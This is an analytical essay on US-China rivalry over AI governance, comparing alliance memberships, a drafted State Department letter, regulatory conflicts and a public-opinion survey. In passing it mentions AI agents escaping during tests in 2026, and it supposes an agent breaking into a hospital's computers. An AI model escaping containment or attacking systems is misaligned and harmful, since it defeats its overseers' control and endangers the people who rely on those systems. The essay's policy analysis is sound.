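The United States and China are competing, but mostly over partners, chips and customers. Both recruit other countries, and American officials have drafted a letter telling partners to choose a side. There is much less evidence that either government gets its partners to adopt safety rules that conflict with the other's.

Countries can oversee AI differently without competing, as Britain and Japan do. In a contest between visions of global governance, the main sponsors would recruit third countries, make membership exclusive and press governments to choose between them. They would also promote conflicting rules, so that a developer couldn't follow one side's without breaking the other's.

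### Both sides are recruiting

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten governments joined Pax Silica, the US-led alliance on AI supply chains, at its June summit, bringing it to 24 members. Days later the State Department offered $1 million to $50 million for each of three projects to build a system that speeds up shipments of chips and minerals. Panama's ports will try it first.

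WAICO grew from 29 signatories in July to 38 by November. In September, Xi Jinping urged the BRICS group of emerging economies to set up an open-source AI community, according to the Associated Press.

The US and Chinese governments both train people from countries they hope to win over. *US-China AI rivalry becomes a battle to export competing tech governance visions* (Mbachu, 2026) describes a US-sponsored course in Burkina Faso that teaches young people the basics of AI on American technology. A college in Suzhou teaches industrial automation to Indonesians and Laotians, along with "the Chinese perspective on AI". The US has also announced a "Tech Corps" of volunteers who will promote American models abroad, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*.

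None of this commits the trainees' governments to anything. The training looks more like competition for future customers than an attempt to export regulation, although people who learn on one country's tools may later find that country's standards more familiar.

### Who belongs to what?

The Tribune's *India joins US-led declaration to safeguard AI supply chains* makes it possible to list all 24 members of Pax Silica. Three articles together name 16 of the 21 countries behind the statement "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models": The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) and The Independent Singapore's *Singapore to sign joint statement on AI safety with 21 other nations*. For WAICO, 21 of the 38 signatories are known.

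The first table shows how many known members each pair of arrangements shares. The shaded diagonal gives each arrangement's total number of known members. The EU counts as one member, and a country counts only if it signed for itself.

| | Network of institutes | WAICO | 21-country statement | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of institutes | 10 | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| WAICO | 0 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
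| 21-country statement | 5 | 1 | 17 | 9 |
| Pax Silica | 7 | 1 | 9 | 24 |

The next table names the members.

| Belongs to | Members | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Network, 21-country statement and Pax Silica | Australia, EU, Singapore | 3 |
| WAICO, 21-country statement and Pax Silica | Kazakhstan | 1 |
| Network and 21-country statement | Canada, Kenya | 2 |
| Network and Pax Silica | Japan, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | 4 |
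| 21-country statement and Pax Silica | Finland, Germany, Netherlands, Norway, United Arab Emirates | 5 |
| Network only | France | 1 |
| 21-country statement only | Bahrain, Denmark, Ireland, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye | 6 |
| Pax Silica only | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Greece, India, Israel, Panama, Philippines, Qatar, Sweden | 11 |
| WAICO only | China and 19 others | 20 |

On paper, the membership looks much like two camps. Fifteen of the 53 known members belong to more than one arrangement, and Kazakhstan is the only one of the fifteen known to be in WAICO. The other 20 known WAICO members belong to none of the other three arrangements.

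Gaps in the membership lists could change the picture slightly. Kenya, for example, could be one of WAICO's unidentified African members. The separation could also have arisen without any rivalry, because these groups want different things from their members. Pax Silica looks for countries with chips, minerals or ports, and the network is for governments with some interest in testing, so Laos has little reason to apply to either.

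Kazakhstan's case shows that a country could sign up to both camps in the summer of 2026. It joined Pax Silica on 25 June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Its president then backed the 21-country statement in September. According to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*, the Kazakh government hoped that Pax Silica would bring investment, technology transfer and high-tech manufacturing.

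The tables leave out the AI Opportunity Statement, which the United States and 34 other countries signed in June, because no full list of signatories has turned up. TechCentral reports that South Africa didn't sign it. The tables also leave out the San Francisco Declaration, an agreement to protect sensitive technologies and infrastructure that ten Pax Silica members signed on 15 November, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Kazakhstan was one of 14 members that didn't sign, so its absence proves little.

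### Has Washington told its partners to choose?

Kazakhstan's double membership alarmed American officials. On 14 August, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, warning them that they couldn't also join a competing framework. *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (Martina, 2026) quotes the draft, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The draft rules out "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own", though it doesn't name China.

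The draft letter describes signing the Pax Silica Declaration as a commitment, but at least 11 of its intended recipients had signed only the Opportunity Statement, a symbolic text about a "common purpose" and "shared vision" with the United States. The letter would therefore have held them to more than they had agreed to.

The report rests on an unnamed official and an undated draft that Reuters had seen. The State Department neither confirmed nor denied the report, refusing to discuss "purportedly leaked internal documents". El-Taher (2026) wrote two days later that the department hadn't sent the letter, and there has been no public sign since that it did. The draft is good evidence that some officials wanted to make partners choose, but it doesn't show that any government has received the demand.

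El-Taher points out that countries relying on American technology could face export controls on advanced chips and restrictions on dealing with Chinese companies. Ministers in those countries already know this, and some may have kept their countries out of WAICO without a letter or any other request to do so.

China hasn't publicly asked WAICO's members to leave Pax Silica, and its ambassador invited the United States to join WAICO. Beijing loses little by this, since a larger membership would make its organisation look more important. China may also be gaining its own way to apply pressure, as it is considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models, according to Martina.

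### Can a developer obey everyone's rules?

For now, a developer can usually obey more than one jurisdiction's rules, though the paperwork is tiresome. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison by Gomez and others of incident reporting under California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act. California's duties concern "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", and neither term has a direct counterpart in the EU's law. A company might have to classify the same accident twice and write two reports, but it could still obey both laws.

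Rules are incompatible when one government forbids what another requires. The closest case so far was between allies. In September the White House reportedly asked American developers to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. If British law had required access before those tests, a company would have had to disobey one of the two governments.

China's content rules could create a similar conflict if other countries adopted them. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology has a safety benchmark that covers "sensitive politics", including territorial sovereignty. An American company selling to a country that used such a test might have to train its model to give Beijing's answer about Taiwan, and American politicians would object. We found no confirmed case of a WAICO member adopting such a test.

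### The case that the contest is real

*China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) makes the fullest argument that rival visions of global governance are competing. Audrye Wong is a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, and studies how China uses economic power and propaganda abroad.

Most countries haven't settled their AI rules, and Wong and Fedasiuk argue that a government that writes the standards everyone else follows gives its own companies an advantage, because those companies already comply. China has proposed a global initiative or action plan in each of the past few years and presents itself to developing countries as a generous partner, while the United States has mostly avoided multilateral meetings. Cheap Chinese models with published weights are also spreading quickly. Wong and Fedasiuk think this could entrench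 Chinese standards, which put the regime's security first, and raise costs for American companies. They accept that China's diplomacy may be mostly symbolic but say it still wins goodwill. They want Washington to take part in international talks instead of leaving them to Beijing.

Chinese open models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face last year, according to Fortune figures cited in Kumari (2026), *AI slow down*. On one platform, they could handle about three-quarters of the engineering tasks at roughly a fifth of the cost of American models.

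The argument that the spread of Chinese models will also spread Chinese standards is weaker. Kumari notes that DoorDash, Airbnb and Siemens are experimenting with Chinese models, but neither the United States nor Germany has adopted Chinese rules as a result. Once a company has downloaded the weights, it can run the model under whatever law applies where it operates.

Chinese models used abroad may still reflect some of China's preferences. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2025), in *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression*, argue that China is exporting its governance model and that democracies need to act. A chatbot trained to avoid Chinese political subjects will probably keep avoiding them in Jakarta unless someone retrains it. That is a good reason to test foreign models for political bias, but a government that uses such a chatbot hasn't agreed to censor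 anything.

Tanner and colleagues give a more sceptical account of both camps. They summarise a private July discussion among people who work on AI policy, without naming the speakers. Several doubted that Pax Silica had much to offer, since it had no public plan. Others described WAICO as mainly for show. Even so, some worried that the two would make people think of AI governance as a choice between Washington and Beijing. That could happen even if neither organisation achieves much, because ministers may start to treat every technical proposal as a sign of loyalty.

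### The case against two camps

American and Chinese officials use much of the same language about AI's dangers. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) argues that the major powers are beginning to agree about catastrophic risks even as they fight over chips and supply chains. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise observed that Chinese law now contains the same risk categories as the international expert reports on AI safety: misuse, malfunction and systemic risk.

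Governments can agree on the dangers of AI and still compete over who manages them. The United States and China were among the 86 countries that signed a declaration in New Delhi in February calling for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI. eNCA's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reports that the declaration contained no concrete commitments to regulate. Just Security found growing convergence between the two countries' 2025 action plans, but also noted that China had framed its plan in opposition to American export controls.

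The direct talks are somewhat better evidence. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, and Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits them with a more pragmatic approach to AI. The Associated Press wrote that little had come of the meeting by mid-September. The two governments then agreed on a regular dialogue and an incident channel, though nobody has confirmed that the channel works. Talks like these limit a rivalry without ending it, as arms control did during the Cold War.

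The membership lists are stronger evidence against the idea of two camps. Nine of Pax Silica's 24 members, counting the EU, also signed the statement calling for compulsory testing, which is far from the Trump administration's position. Trump promised not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry two days before the leaders published the statement, according to The Jakarta Post. Governments can evidently join an American supply-chain alliance without sharing America's view of regulation.

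Another group of governments met on 9 November, mostly by video, at the invitation of France's president, Emmanuel Macron. Nine of them signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026): Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. France, Japan and the United Kingdom had not joined the September statement. The declaration refers to that statement and to the network of institutes as foundations for its own work, so it does not seem to be a rival to either.

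Nine companies signed too, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, although the US government didn't. They promised to disclose known risks and to be able to shut down models within their control, including during training. The French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models. Her government had signed a common text while keeping its own system, so there was a difference in approach but not much of a contest.

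### Is the real division between those who build frontier models and those who don't?

The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, according to UN scientific panel figures that Tanner and colleagues cite. Both governments stayed out of the 21-country statement and the Paris Declaration. On this view, the important contest is between the two countries that host frontier developers and everyone affected by what those developers release.

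Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes many countries as dependent on technology they neither develop nor fully control. In practice, these countries often choose between closed American systems and open Chinese ones. Kumari warns that if the United States and China treat AI mainly as a race, other countries will have less say over the rules.

The consultations before the UN's July meeting on AI governance drew more than 1,500 submissions and offer some evidence of rival visions. Governments were the only type of participant to put building countries' AI capacity first, while most other types put safety first. Most countries have no frontier developer, so it makes sense that their governments ask for computing power and skills before better tests.

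Countries outside the AI frontier don't all have equal influence, however. Schwab and colleagues report that eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its 2024 AI convention. Five were Latin American and the other six were rich countries. None were from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. Cameroon and Ghana became observers in the relevant committee only in 2025, after the text was final.

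The division also fails to predict who signs what. Japan, South Korea, Britain and France have no frontier developer by Schwab and colleagues' definition, and India has none by any common estimate. Yet all five were missing from the September statement at its launch, as Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global* pointed out. Hosting frontier developers explains American and Chinese behaviour quite well, but explains less about the others, which have their own companies, alliances and hopes of catching up.

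### Do rules spread through markets?

Rules can spread without diplomacy. When the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect, companies rebuilt their systems for storing and processing personal data. Running a weaker version for other countries would then have cost extra, so people outside Europe got some of the same protection. This is known as the Brussels effect.

Christoph and Iradukunda, whom Schwab and colleagues cite, disagree about whether AI will follow the same pattern. Christoph thinks developers will sell one model everywhere and vary only the paperwork. Iradukunda expects the EU's Code of Practice to become the worldwide baseline for companies that signed it, because its measures apply to the model itself.

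They disagree less than it seems. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, because reducing their risks may require changing the models themselves. He adds that the EU would have to set its requirements early enough to influence how developers build them.

To see where each argument holds, suppose a developer trains its model to refuse requests for help with biological weapons because the Code requires it to reduce that risk. The refusal is part of the model, so a user in Lagos gets the same protection as one in Lyon. The developer also runs a separate filter that blocks suspicious requests before they reach the model, but it can switch that filter off in Nigeria within minutes. The developer sends its safety report to the AI Office, and Nigerian officials have no right to read it.

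Iradukunda is therefore probably right about safety training, and Christoph about documents and oversight. Filters and access rules fall somewhere in between. Developers already vary these a good deal. Anthropic, for example, at first offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. As more of a model's protection comes from filters and access rules, less of it will spread automatically.

China can also exert influence through the market. If a developer trains a model to pass the Chinese content review and then publishes the weights, foreign users may encounter the same refusals. They won't have a Chinese regulator who can order corrections, though some may prefer that.

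### What do people in seven countries want?

Governments often say they are pursuing what their citizens want. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested this claim with a survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The survey company Dynata questioned at least 2,000 people in each country in December 2025, using quotas for age, gender and education.

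Respondents saw pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and chose the one they preferred. Each proposal favoured either innovation or safety, put either the government or technology companies in charge, and worked either nationally or internationally. In this method, called a conjoint experiment, the researchers varied the features at random to measure how much each one affected people's choices. They repeated the exercise for AI in the workplace, in policing and in war.

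Across all seven countries, people chose proposals that favoured safety 12 percentage points more often than those that favoured innovation, roughly 56% to 44%. The preferences for government control and for international rules were only about a quarter as large. The results differed by country.

| Country | Safety or innovation? | Government or companies? | International or national? |
|---|---|---|---|
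| China | No clear preference | Government | National |
| United States | Safety | Government | No clear preference |
| Germany | Safety | Government | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety | Government | International |
| Brazil | Safety | Companies, slightly | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |

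Chinese respondents leaned towards safety, but the difference was small enough that chance could explain it. The two countries where people didn't favour international rules are the two that host frontier developers, which fits the idea that those countries differ from the rest.

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the EU's approach is closest to what people want and that the American approach is furthest away, even from what Americans want. The Chinese approach matches the public's preference for government control but not the preference across the seven countries for international rules.

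The survey is much less useful for predicting what governments will do. American respondents preferred safety and government control, but their government chose voluntary promises. Germany is the only EU country in the sample, and German respondents don't represent Poles or Greeks. Chinese citizens can't vote out a government that ignores their preferences, and some may be reluctant to tell a survey company that they disagree with it.

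The questions were also fairly abstract. Nobody asked respondents whether an institute should test frontier models before release, or told them what the proposals would cost or which countries would write the international rules. An American who likes international rules in general might change her mind if China had a veto. The researchers expect opinions to shift as people experience AI, and the survey took place before Anthropic announced Mythos and the agent escapes of 2026 occurred.

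### What could rivalry cost, and what could it gain?

Rival groups may waste effort by testing the same models in different ways. A hospital in Kazakhstan choosing a chatbot could end up with two safety scores that nobody can compare. In July the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology invited organisations around the world to pool their methods for evaluating models, according to Tanner and colleagues. The network of institutes already runs joint exercises for a similar purpose, but even its members have had to work hard to understand why their results differ.

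Both groups could also miss some dangers. Gomez and others found that neither California's law nor the EU's combines related incidents that are each too small to report, and that neither requires companies to report near misses. If countries also stop sharing information across the political divide, a common cause behind several small failures becomes even harder to notice.

The most serious harm would probably be slow warnings. Suppose an agent built on a Chinese model breaks into the computers of a hospital in Laos, and a hospital in Chile uses the same model. Laos belongs to WAICO and Chile to Pax Silica. A warning sent through official channels might have to go from Vientiane to Beijing, then to Washington, then to Santiago. Security researchers might well spread it faster, and the Paris Declaration sensibly proposes building on existing cybersecurity arrangements. But researchers can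 only pass on what a government or company is willing to reveal.

Competition can also be useful, because nobody yet knows which system of oversight works best. If every country had copied the EU's focus on models already on the market, all of them would have had the same gap when agents began escaping during tests. With several systems in use, governments can see which one catches problems early, but only if they publish comparable results. The signatories of the Paris Declaration have promised to do so for findings that aren't sensitive.

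Smaller states also gain some bargaining power. A government that both sides want as a partner can ask for training, data centres or better access to models. It can also use open Chinese models as a fallback in case it loses access to American ones. When the US government cut off foreign access to Fable 5 in June, users abroad had to find another model, and Tanner and colleagues report that many Pax Silica members wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American models. But if the State Department sends its letter, partners, starting with Kazakhstan, may have to give up WAICO's training and technology to stay in the American coalition.
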